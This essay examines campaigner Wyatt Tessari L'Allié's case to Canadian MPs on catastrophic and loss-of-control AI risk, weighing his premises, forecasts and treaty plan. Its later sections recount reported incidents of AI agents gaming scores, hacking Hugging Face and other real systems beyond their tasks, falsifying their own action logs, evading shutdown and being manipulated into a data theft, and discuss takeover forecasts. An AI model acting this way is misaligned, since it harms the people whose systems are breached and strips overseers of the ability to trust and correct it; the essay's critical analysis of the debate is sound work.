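# Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's public case on catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

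## Who Tessari L'Allié is and where he has made his case

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié is a Canadian campaigner on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2022 he founded AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), an Ottawa non-profit, and he is still its executive director. Through it he presses the federal government to prepare for what he usually calls smarter-than-human AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in all domains. He argues that a few large companies are trying to build such AI, admit they do not know how to control it, and could succeed within years. He says the world might never recover if the AI turned against people or if someone used it to make weapons of mass destruction. He argues that only governments acting together have the authority to prevent that.

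The best-known Canadians to give this warning are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tessari L'Allié came to the subject through environmental politics, before it was widely debated in public.

### From climate change to AI

Tessari L'Allié was previously an engineer, filmmaker and climate advocate, according to FWD50's *Wyatt Tessari L'Allié*, a speaker's biography for a digital-government conference. He also ran for office three times as a Green, under the name Wyatt Tessari, and lost each time. According to the Canadian Elections Database's *Wyatt Tessari*, he took 1.5% of the vote federally in the Quebec riding of Mégantic–L'Érable in 2011; 8.7%, or 1,573 votes, provincially in Burnaby-Edmonds, British Columbia, in 2013; and 2.8% federally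 in Burnaby South in October 2015.

*Doom, Inc*, Brownell's (2023) long article for the business news site The Logic, reports that Tessari L'Allié used to think climate change was the defining issue of the time, but that books he started reading in 2015, the year of his last campaign, convinced him AI risk was a stronger candidate. One of them was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection co-edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of its essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, argues that simply assuming a superintelligent AI will be friendly is an obvious path to catastrophe, and that people have to work out how to align such a system with human values before they build it.

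Brownell describes the conversion in only a few lines and does not say which argument persuaded Tessari L'Allié. In testimony years later, Tessari L'Allié made a point close to Yudkowsky's, that the danger comes from accident or poor design and requires no malice, though he did not mention Yudkowsky in either of his two main opening statements to Parliament. His background as a climate campaigner also shows. In January 2026 he reminded MPs that the world had taken decades to reach a global agreement on the environment, and gave that as a reason to start drafting an AI treaty before a crisis hits.

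After 2015 he spent several years doing research and wrote a book, *A Path Forward This Century*. In 2021 he moved to Ottawa to turn the work into advocacy and began connecting Canadians who shared his concern.

### AI Governance and Safety Canada

That network became AIGS Canada, which incorporated in 2023. AIGS Canada's *Who we are* describes the organisation as a nonpartisan not-for-profit and a community of people across the country. It traces the organisation's origin to the question of what people can do in Canada, and from Canada, to make AI turn out well. That includes laws, public services and preparation at home, as well as whatever influence a middle-sized country has abroad. Tessari L'Allié emphasises this influence heavily because companies outside Canada drive most of the development that worries him.

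The group's stated aims are to give people who care about the subject a place to work together, and to give every major stakeholder the awareness, connections and support to act. For the first aim, it runs events, a newsletter and an online discussion group. For the second, it makes policy submissions. In late 2025 its website listed a team of seven, a board of seven and four advisers, with Tessari L'Allié and the policy lead, Kathrin Gardhouse, on both the team and the board. One adviser, Mario Gibney, also has the title of co-founder.

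AIGS Canada says individual Canadian donors fund its work. Tessari L'Allié told Brownell that it accepts no foreign funding, though he personally received two grants in 2022 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to the effective altruism movement.

### The terms he uses

Much of his vocabulary comes from the AI industry. A frontier lab is a company building the most capable AI models; he named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples in January 2024 and again in October 2025. His October 2025 white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), has the fullest definitions of the systems these labs hope to build. In it, he explains artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the industry's name for the earliest AI able to "match or outcompete" people under real-world conditions. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means vastly smarter systems, which he expects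 shortly after AGI. "Smarter-than-human AI" covers both.

This sets a higher bar for AGI than good exam results would. He grants that current systems already surpass people in breadth of knowledge, persuasion and speed, but he thinks people are still clearly better at critical thinking, leading organisations and caring for others. AGI would have to match people in those areas too.

Tessari L'Allié's argument depends partly on his definition of AGI, which shifts slightly. On one page he says AGI can "match or outcompete" people. On the next, where he turns to accidents, he says AGI systems will "by definition" be able to outperform them. The difference matters because other people, with more numbers and resources, might well contain a system that merely matches a capable person. A system that outperforms everyone would be harder to contain, so a reader who accepts the second version has already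 accepted a good part of the conclusion.

Loss of control here means a state in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Tessari L'Allié often adds "permanent" because he worries that nobody would get a second attempt. He sometimes uses the phrase more loosely when answering questions. At the January 2026 hearing, an MP asked whether anyone could still tell a genuine video from a deepfake, a fabricated but convincing recording. When the MP concluded that "we've already lost control", Tessari L'Allié said yes. Being unable to identify deepfakes is a real problem of evidence and trust, but it can arise without any machine resisting its operators, so his answer was not a claim that the catastrophe he warns of has begun.

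### Where he has made the case

Most of his argument is in white papers and in testimony to House of Commons committees. Two of the early texts concern Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and two proposed acts on privacy and personal data. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The whole bill died in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Tracker, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session.

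The dates below come mainly from AIGS Canada's *News* and from the parliamentary record.

| Date | Text | Form and audience |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Governing AI: A Plan for Canada* | First white paper, for the federal government |
| 3 November 2023 | Recommendations on Bill C-27 | Written brief to the industry committee |
| 28 November 2023 | Rebuttal to "Doom, Inc." | Reply on AIGS Canada's website |
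| 29 January 2024 | Opening statement and answers on Bill C-27 | Testimony to the industry committee |
| 26 June 2024 | Updated recommendations for 2024/25 | Second white paper |
| 21 October 2025 | *Preparing for the AI Crisis: A Plan for Canada* | Third white paper, also part of a submission to the AI minister's consultation |
| 27 October 2025 | Statement on AI and the creative industries | Testimony to the heritage committee |
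| 26 January 2026 | Statement and answers on AI and its regulation | Testimony to the ethics committee |

The January 2024 statement is the most compact version of his whole argument. In five minutes, he claims that AI will surpass people, describes the dangers to safety and jobs, and addresses how much time remains and what the bill should do. AIGS Canada published the full text as *"Canada's on us" L'Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*. In it he also distinguishes the two dangers that organise his later work, the weaponisation problem (people using AI that surpasses them to design or use weapons of mass destruction) and the control problem (the system itself acting against people who cannot stop it). The witness list in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology* also includes a lawyer from an AI industry body, a law professor, the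 head of an AI company and two representatives of the Red Cross.

The heritage committee was studying a narrower subject, AI's effect on the creative industries, and Tessari L'Allié used it to raise the larger one. Other witnesses discussed copyright, video games and social media marketing. According to the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Meeting* (2025), he told MPs that models that must copy millions of books and songs to learn are "a passing phase". He said future systems would learn from far less, much as a human brain does, and that within a few years AI could be producing over 90% of what Canadians see on their platforms. He offered no evidence for that figure, saying only that such a situation could easily come about. He then asked the MPs what they would do once AI could write every bill and speech better than they could, and asked the same question of his own non-profit.

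The ethics committee gave him the most time to make his case. He had the first hour to himself because winter roads delayed the second witness, and MPs from several parties questioned him on topics ranging from superintelligence to data centres' water use. This testimony is the only one of these texts in which he had to defend his argument at length and without notes.

His press interviews add little to his case on catastrophic risk because they were about other AI topics. CBC's *The National* spoke to him in February 2024 about deepfakes, and The Canadian Press interviewed him in October 2025 about AI in antibiotic treatment. In the extract of the second interview that AIGS Canada reproduces, he welcomed the technology as a step forward so long as humans verify its predictions. AIGS Canada's news list for November 2023 to October 2025 has twelve items, none of them a newspaper op-ed. The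 closest is the rebuttal to The Logic, published on the organisation's own site.

Tessari L'Allié speaks to committees in both official languages, so some of his most telling remarks exist in English only as Parliament's translation from the French, and readers should not rely heavily on any single word of them. His position has also changed, so a quotation without a date can misstate what he wants. In October 2023 he spoke at a small rally on Parliament Hill, one of several held that day to demand a ban on superintelligent AI, but told Brownell that AIGS Canada was not itself calling for a pause in development. By January 2026 he was telling MPs that governments should pause the building of uncontrollable systems until someone knows how to make them safe.

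### A generalist's case

Early in the ethics committee hearing, an MP addressed Tessari L'Allié as "an expert in this field". A few minutes later he told another MP, "I refer to experts in the field," according to the official translation in the House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026), and called himself "more of a generalist" with an interest in where government and technology meet. Three months earlier, he had told the heritage committee that his organisation had broad expertise in AI. The remarks are compatible because the earlier one was about his organisation, but his description of himself as a generalist is the better guide to how he argues.

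He kept to it for most of the hour. On chatbots and young people's mental health, he deferred to the absent witness, who had more experience. He could not say exactly what data had gone into ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He thought Canada needed a regulator able to change its rules weekly or even daily, but told the committee he lacked the expertise to say how to set one up. These admissions make him a more believable witness on the matters he does claim to know.

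Tessari L'Allié himself argues that if a system can outdo people at everything, people may be unable to stop it, and a listener can check the premises of that argument without technical training. For most of the rest of his case, he reports what others have told him or said in public. In January 2024 he cited the hundreds of experts who had signed the extinction statement, research from the top labs, and engineers whom AIGS Canada had talked to. Two years later he cited the labs' chief executives and former employees who had left as whistle-blowers. Many of these people know the technology far better than he does, but some of them also sell it. The engineers were unnamed, and their views reached Parliament second-hand. He asks MPs to trust his sources more than himself on whether the danger is near and whether anyone is on course to control it.

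## Why he thinks smarter-than-human AI could cause a catastrophe

In the January 2024 opening statement that AIGS Canada published, Tessari L'Allié's premises, numbered and shortened, are these:

1. AI gets better by the day, while human intelligence stays roughly the same.
2. Sooner or later, therefore, AI will outperform people in every domain, including reasoning, caring for people and handling real-world complexity.
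3. If a person can design or use a weapon of mass destruction, AI of that kind can too, so in the wrong hands it could do unprecedented harm. This is the weaponisation problem.
4. A system smarter than people can, by definition, outcompete them. If accident or poor design leads it to treat them as a threat and act against them, they will not be able to stop it. This is the control problem.
5. Without proper precautions, AI systems above a certain threshold of intelligence "may behave adversarially by default".

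The control problem depends on his fifth premise, although he introduced it with "Moreover", as if it were extra support. The fourth premise describes what would happen if a system turned against people, but gives no reason to expect that one will.

### Better at everything

He called the second premise obvious, but it doesn't follow from the first. AI could keep improving without ever passing a given level if each gain is smaller than the last, and it could improve quickly in some abilities while stalling in others. To get from "improving" to "better at everything", he needs progress to continue at something like its recent pace and to extend to the abilities that lag behind.

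By October 2025 Tessari L'Allié was more careful. In the white paper, he says nobody knows how many technical breakthroughs still separate current systems from AGI, or whether exponential progress will continue. He treats both as questions about how much time governments have, and does not consider that AGI might never arrive. This omission matters less for his purposes than it might seem, because a government that gave AI an even chance of levelling off would still have to plan for the possibility that it doesn't.

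### Weapons

The second premise implies half of the third, because AI that outperforms people in every domain would also outperform them at designing weapons. But using a weapon can take more than expertise. A physicist who knows exactly how a nuclear bomb works still needs enriched uranium, a plant to make it in, and usually a state to pay for both. Biological weapons need less equipment, so a lack of expertise is a larger part of what stops an attacker, and AI would supply that expertise. The example he gave in January 2026 was biological. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) for the ethics committee, he said that people can already use AI to create new viruses the human body would struggle to fight. He cited no source for this.

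The weaponisation problem is much easier to argue for than the control problem because the malice comes from people, so the argument doesn't depend on what an AI system would want. It requires only that the wrong people get access. AI companies try to prevent this with automated filters, which sometimes fail. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its own risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The rating was still no higher than "low".

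When Tessari L'Allié returned to the industry committee in March 2026, he gave a milder example of misuse. In the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) for that meeting, he describes how hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into breaking into Mexican government systems and stealing data on more than 100 million people. He stressed that the tool had planned and carried out most of the campaign. The theft was far less serious than mass killing, but it showed criminals using a general-purpose product to do most of a hacking team's work.

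### Why would it turn on anyone?

Being smarter than people also doesn't by itself make a system unstoppable. A chess program that can beat every human still can't stop anyone from unplugging it. To resist its operators, a system needs access to networks, money, other computers or people who will act for it. Tessari L'Allié replied in January 2026 that an AI that understands people's actions better than they do, and acts faster, could thwart their plans, and that security forces would then be no defence. That is plausible for a system that already has wide access. By March he was describing agents that work alone for hours, send emails, make phone calls and handle payments, which means companies are giving AI some of that access themselves.

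Intent is harder to establish than ability, because a system can be more capable than people without having a hostile goal. An engineer could in principle build a brilliant system that is indifferent to being switched off. His argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, but he gave it thin support in 2024. He referred to a "growing body of evidence" backed by research at the top labs, without naming any study. He then said this was why hundreds of leading experts had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but that statement gives no reasons, and some signatories may have been thinking of terrorists.

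Lab employees have since spoken more bluntly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported in September 2026 that the researcher's warning followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. The estimate is good evidence that well-placed people are frightened, but little evidence of how such a catastrophe would happen.

In 2024, Tessari L'Allié described a hypothetical system that interpreted human beings as a "threat". In January 2026, he described one that interpreted them as an obstacle to achieving the goal it was given. The second version is better because it comes closer to a mechanism and doesn't require a machine that feels threatened. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, has more resources and stops others from changing its instructions, so people who might switch it off are an obstacle. Researchers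 call this instrumental convergence. Tessari L'Allié did not use the term with the ethics committee, but he gave MPs an example of it when he said a system might calculate that copying itself onto other servers would let it finish its task if the first server went down.

This explains how conflict could arise without malice, but not how strong the tendency is in the systems companies actually train, or whether better training could remove it. He also left both questions open in 2024 with the words "may" and "without proper safety precautions".

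### No second chance

In January 2024 he told MPs that if an advanced system took action against people, "we will not be able to stop it". The October 2025 white paper makes a weaker claim, that there is "no guarantee" that anyone could ever regain control. He repeated this weaker claim to the ethics committee in January 2026.

The first claim is a prediction, and he had no way to know it was true. The second is much easier to defend, perhaps too easy, because nobody can guarantee much about a technology that does not exist yet. It puts the burden of proof on the companies to show that they could recover control, rather than on him to show that they couldn't. But later in the same hearing he again made a flat prediction, saying that security forces would be unable to defend people against AI that could outthink and outpace them.

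The lack of a "guarantee" matters because of how much could be lost, which he illustrated by comparing AI with nuclear power. He told the committee that a reactor meltdown is terrible, but other countries carry on and people get over it in time, whereas a disaster with smarter-than-human AI might leave nobody a second chance. In the white paper, he makes the same point by comparing AGI to a spaceship. He writes that AGI is at least as complicated to build, and that all of humanity will be on the first test flight.

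Engineers usually make dangerous things safe by investigating failures, which works only if enough people survive to investigate. The test-flight comparison is therefore apt if the first serious loss of control is also the last, but much less apt if people first learn what they need to know from smaller failures. Tessari L'Allié believes that smaller failures are already happening, which is in some tension with the comparison. He can hold both views if people ignore the small failures, or if those failures reveal little about how a far more capable system would fail. Anthropic has conceded something like the second possibility. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and lists as one limitation of that assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

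### The behaviours he would ban

When an MP asked in January 2026 which AI capabilities Canada should prohibit, he named systems that:

- refuse to be shut off
- deceive the user
- modify themselves without being asked
- copy themselves onto other machines
- commandeer resources, for instance by stealing to complete a task

Each of these weakens a particular check. A developer who has tested a system learns little about what it will do after it rewrites itself, and switching off one computer does not stop a system that has copies running on ten others. Deception is arguably the worst of the five, because it undermines the tests that would reveal the rest. In March he added to the list systems that evade monitoring or create other AI systems.

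He said he meant the list to mirror the EU's AI Act. It borrows the Act's category of unacceptable risk more than its contents, since the Act mostly bans uses such as social scoring. He had urged for years that Canadian law should cover capabilities as well as uses. In *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations*, a written brief on Bill C-27, Tessari L'Allié (2024) argued that unprompted self-modification and active deception carry high or unacceptable risks whatever the system is for. He also wanted the law to cover research and development, because the weaponisation and control problems arise before a company puts anything on sale. At the January 2024 hearing (record on openparliament.ca), he said that someone could steal or hack a finished system that had never left the lab, and that accidents can happen during research.

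Enforcement is difficult because a company can't promise that its model will never deceive anyone as easily as it can promise not to use the model for social scoring. Tessari L'Allié says developers can't reliably predict what their models will do.

### Barrett asks for evidence

At the ethics committee in January 2026, Conservative MP Michael Barrett opened the questioning by asking what specific, evidence-based risks justified the kind of urgent federal intervention Tessari L'Allié wanted, and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear.

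Tessari L'Allié cited early warning signs: chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide, effects on young people's jobs, record levels of scams, and AI-powered cyberattacks. He said these harms need attention but are "not in themselves a justification for whole-of-government action". In his view, they matter because of where AI is heading. He described today's relatively simple systems as "teenager AI" and said the leading labs are open about building something smarter than people.

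Barrett was polite and apparently unmoved. He finished by suggesting that Parliament might have to deal with the serious present harms first.

His concession was honest, but his answer still relied almost entirely on extrapolation, and most of his examples were poor ones to extrapolate from. A chatbot that encourages suicide shows that its maker cannot reliably control what it says, but nobody lost the ability to turn it off. Scams are a small-scale form of weaponisation, and job losses involve neither weaponisation nor loss of control. The comparison with teenagers also makes the extrapolation more persuasive because teenagers reliably become adults, though most of them also become easier to trust as they grow up. He gave better evidence to another MP half an hour later, when he said that labs were starting to see AI systems modify themselves and commandeer resources in test settings.

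By March he was leading with that kind of evidence, telling the industry committee that loss-of-control incidents had begun. He said agents had stolen passwords, harassed developers and modified themselves to evade shutdown, often while pursuing mundane goals. An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, he said, had secretly hacked its way to mining cryptocurrency while working on an unrelated task. He called these incidents precursors to agents that could escape human control permanently. The next witness was David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led Anthropic's alignment evaluation team. Duvenaud agreed that very capable models raise serious loss-of-control risks, then turned to what he considered a different challenge, the permanent replacement of human workers.

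### What the incidents of 2026 add

Much stronger evidence came that July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

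Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks but still tried to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

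The incident fits Tessari L'Allié's 2026 wording far better than his 2024 wording, because the agents were pursuing a goal that other people's computers stood in the way of, and did not treat people as a threat. It also supports his old complaint about leaving research out of the law, since it happened during a company's own testing. But it was not a loss of control as he uses the term, which means a permanent one. None of the investigators' core findings concerns an agent that refused shutdown or copied itself elsewhere, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

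Anthropic's models did similar things on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In the British government's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, the testers deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

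Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to weak operational security combined with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is roughly what the fifth premise requires. But Anthropic's models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in all these tests, so the results are better evidence about AI without precautions than about AI with them.

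As of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of "very low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based solely on that report.

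This is the best outside support for the "teenager AI" answer. If people are safe mainly because the models can't yet cause a catastrophe, they become less safe as the models improve, unless something else improves too. The models may already be getting closer to that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models' ability to automate AI research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

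Tessari L'Allié's extrapolation has a gap because it assumes that safety methods will not catch up, although companies found faults and started fixing them during the same year of bad incidents. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If that is right, the test flight is a fair comparison, but people will have longer to learn if several more warnings come first.

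### The other crises

In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié puts loss of control under "major accidents and attacks", alongside AGI-powered terrorism, and lists four other crises that he thinks would overlap with it. States might strike pre-emptively to stop a rival from building AGI first. AI and robots could take over all economically valuable work. Mass unemployment would then cut income tax revenue just as more people needed help, and could increase mortgage defaults. The public might also become so hostile to the industry that AI developers needed protection.

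AI that did exactly what its owners asked could cause all four of these crises, which makes them easier to believe in than a machine that resists shutdown. He expects major effects on jobs and geopolitics before any permanent loss of control. The four crises also seem survivable, while loss of control may not be. His timeline includes, with question marks, new economic systems and order restored. War is the exception, and it is also the crisis most closely tied to the control problem. A government that fears losing the AI race has a reason to hurry its labs, and hurried labs are more likely to skip precautions.

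## Why he says time is short and governments must act

Tessari L'Allié does not claim to know when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, though the urgency of the danger depends on it. He quotes others' forecasts, adds a few guesses of his own, and argues that the uncertainty is a reason to hurry.

### The forecasts

His main forecasts come from AIGS Canada's January 2024 statement, the timeline he sketched in the October 2025 white paper, and the January 2026 testimony in the record of Canada's House of Commons.

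| When he gave it | Forecast | Whose it is | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Human-level AI in as little as 2 to 5 years | "Many leading experts" | January 2026 to January 2029 |
| January 2024 | A 5–10% chance of it in 2024 | Unnamed engineers at frontier labs | By the end of 2024 |
| October 2025 | AGI in as little as 1 to 3 years | Leading AI companies | October 2026 to October 2028 |
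| October 2025 | "AGI 2027?" and "ASI 2029?" | His own best estimates | 2027 and 2029 |
| October 2025 | Perhaps under 18 months to put global solutions in place | His own | Before late April 2027 |
| January 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI in 2 to 5 years | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | January 2028 to January 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same in 1 to 3 years | "Other experts" | January 2027 to January 2029 |
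| January 2026 | 10 to 20 years, "if we're lucky" | His own | 2036 to 2046 |

He cited a range of two to five years in 2024 and again in 2026. The earliest date moved from January 2026 to January 2028, so the forecast AI was no closer after two years. The 2024 forecast hasn't failed, since its range runs until January 2029, and the two ranges come from different people talking about slightly different things. The main weakness is that he never followed one forecaster over time, so MPs couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind. His attributions also changed. The white paper credits the range of one to three years to companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but three months later he said the heads of those two companies expected two to five years, and credited the shorter range to "other experts".

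The engineers' forecast for 2024 is the only one whose date has passed, and the absence of human-level AI that year is only weak evidence against it. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a listener trusted two forecasters equally, one who put the chance of human-level AI that year at 10% and one who put it at zero. The first gave a 90% chance to what happened and the second 100%, so the listener's trust in the first falls from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%, and trust in the second rises to about 53%. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take seven years without human-level AI to bring trust in the first down to about a third. The year therefore barely tested the engineers' forecast, and a forecast that is so hard to discredit gives a government little reason to trust the people who made it.

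By late 2026 Paul Christiano, a far better placed source, was giving similar dates under his own name. He co-created the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he raised the alarm about the next three years when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" in that time. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

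An OpenAI board member puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano is forecasting something worse than the arrival of AGI, at roughly the time when Tessari L'Allié tentatively expected ASI. This makes the white paper's dates look less eccentric than they did in October 2025. They could still be wrong, since Christiano's numbers are judgements too, and an uneventful 2027 would barely count against his 10% estimate. As of early December 2026, a little over four of Tessari L'Allié's eighteen months remain.

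### Preparing for the early case

His argument for acting now doesn't depend on any of these forecasts being correct. He told the ethics committee that superintelligence might be twenty years away or that a lab might unveil it tomorrow, though he thought the latter unlikely. Even if it is twenty years away, he said, global solutions "take forever to put in place." He argues that governments should plan for the early case, because if they prepare too soon they can use the extra years to improve their plans, but if they prepare too late they may not get another try. He replied "Exactly" when Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault summed this up as taking precautionary measures.

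This argument works well for cheap measures. Canada could draft treaty text, pay for research into how inspectors might verify a treaty, and ask the public what it wants. If smarter-than-human AI then took until 2045, the country would have lost little more than some diplomats' time.

The white paper calls for the government to reassess the priority of other files, as it did for COVID in 2020, but cabinet can only attend to so many issues. One MP at the hearing reminded him that half of Canadians were within $200 of insolvency. The COVID comparison also has a weakness, because governments changed priorities in 2020 after the virus had started killing people, while he is asking them to do so before an AI catastrophe.

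Precaution alone doesn't determine how big a pivot should be. Preparation is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than that cost, where *p* is the chance that the danger comes soon, *r* is the share of the risk that the preparation removes, and *L* is the loss if the danger comes. If *L* is the end of humanity, almost any *p* would justify spending the entire federal budget, which is absurd. The factor *r* keeps the answer reasonable. A small *r* could still justify a lot, but someone has to argue that it isn't close to zero, and Tessari L'Allié spends far more time on the danger than on how much a Canadian pivot would reduce it.

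Two of his premises are also hard to reconcile. If treaties take decades and the world has eighteen months, a treaty will come too late. He answers that Canada should have the text ready for the great powers to sign when a crisis leaves them no alternative. That is sensible, but it depends on a crisis frightening enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing and mild enough for people to survive.

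### Why not leave it to the labs?

Tessari L'Allié says competition keeps companies building systems that they admit they can't control. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, testified in the second hour of the January 2026 hearing. He said the company had publicly made it a priority to stop ChatGPT from simply reinforcing whatever users said, then released a version without testing for that fault. The tests were well known, and he had run them for less than a dollar. He named competition as a major reason companies don't do better.

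The white paper is harsher about the companies most likely to build AGI first. It calls them "currently not trustworthy" and cites a culture of moving fast and breaking things, "well-documented instances of megalomania", poor cybersecurity, and chants of "Feel the AGI" at corporate parties. The chants are weak evidence. The complaint about security is better supported, because Anthropic has since blamed weak operational security for some of its own incidents.

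In September 2026 the labs' leaders came close to conceding that no lab can safely slow down alone. According to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI development should slow down and that this would require the industry to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. But Amodei was asking the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety, a much smaller role for the state than Tessari L'Allié has in mind. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, on joining OpenAI's board, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

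Tessari L'Allié turns to national governments because, he says, only they have the authority to act for the public and the legal and military means to enforce a decision. He adds that the United Nations is only as effective as its members make it. He told MPs that if companies in downtown Montreal or Toronto were developing a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, nobody would discuss how to balance safety against other goals, and the government would send in the police.

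The United States has already used this kind of power to halt the release of an Anthropic model, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). Canada has no comparable power over the leading labs. He told Thériault that governments are also racing, because they want to win wars and build the strongest economy. Moving the decision from companies to governments therefore doesn't end the race unless governments agree among themselves.

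### Why a global deal

The white paper says a country that pauses alone "will be at the mercy of those who don't", and that economic sanctions probably wouldn't stop a rogue developer. It also says a global pause would need cooperation, verification and enforcement on a scale the world has never seen. Yet Tessari L'Allié thinks a deal is possible because every state shares the fear of a superintelligence that nobody can control. If anyone builds one, he told the ethics committee, everyone loses, including Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

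Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 10, a verified halt on all sides at 5, and a loss of control at −100. If the winner loses control with probability *p*, even a race the government is sure to win is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is less than 5 once *p* exceeds about 4.5%. So a government can prefer a mutual halt even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. But if it expects its rival to build the system anyway, holding back gives up the prize without removing the danger. A deal needs leaders who believe the risk is real and inspectors who can detect cheating, and pointing out that "we are all in the same boat" doesn't provide either.

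He is vague about what the deal would contain, which could be anything from a statement of shared principles to enforced limits on development. The white paper lists several strategies others have proposed, including a pooled research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, equal access to the latest models for all nations, and a "pivotal act" in which the first lab to build AGI safely uses it to police everyone else's. He doesn't choose between them, but says every responsible path requires a global deal. That claim is easy to defend when a statement of principles would count as a deal. A lab could carry out the pivotal act without asking any other country, so he must either think that path is irresponsible or think it needs a deal for reasons he doesn't give.

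### The plan for Canada

The white paper gave the federal government until the third quarter of 2026 to do four things:

1. **Pivot to meet the crisis.** Set up a permanent AGI task force under the prime minister, with key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers.
2. **Lead the global response.** Start international talks on AGI, host a summit by early 2026 and fund research on how to govern it.
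3. **Build resilience at home.** Secure computing capacity, protect critical infrastructure, prepare for lost income tax, require labels on AI output and ban unacceptable capabilities.
4. **Start a national conversation.** Consult people across the country on the main decisions about AGI, and use the answers in domestic and foreign policy.

The second matters most to his argument because he says domestic action alone can't protect Canadians. He thinks Canada would make a good broker because it is stable and well regarded, has strong AI researchers, and is unlikely to build AGI first, which gives other countries less reason to suspect its motives. He also calls Prime Minister Mark Carney, who has worked on financial, COVID and climate crises, arguably the best-placed national leader for the job.

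Later in the same hearing, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, offered MPs a precedent. In 1957 the Canadian industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed helped shape Soviet thinking on nuclear weapons. This is a good example of influence without power, but a discouraging one for anyone who wants quick results, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until eleven years after the first meeting.

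There is no sign that Canada hosted an AGI summit in early 2026. Carney urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos that January, but in June a policy adviser told a closed-door meeting in Ottawa that the speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. The adviser also said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that Canada needed a coalition before it could make such a statement.

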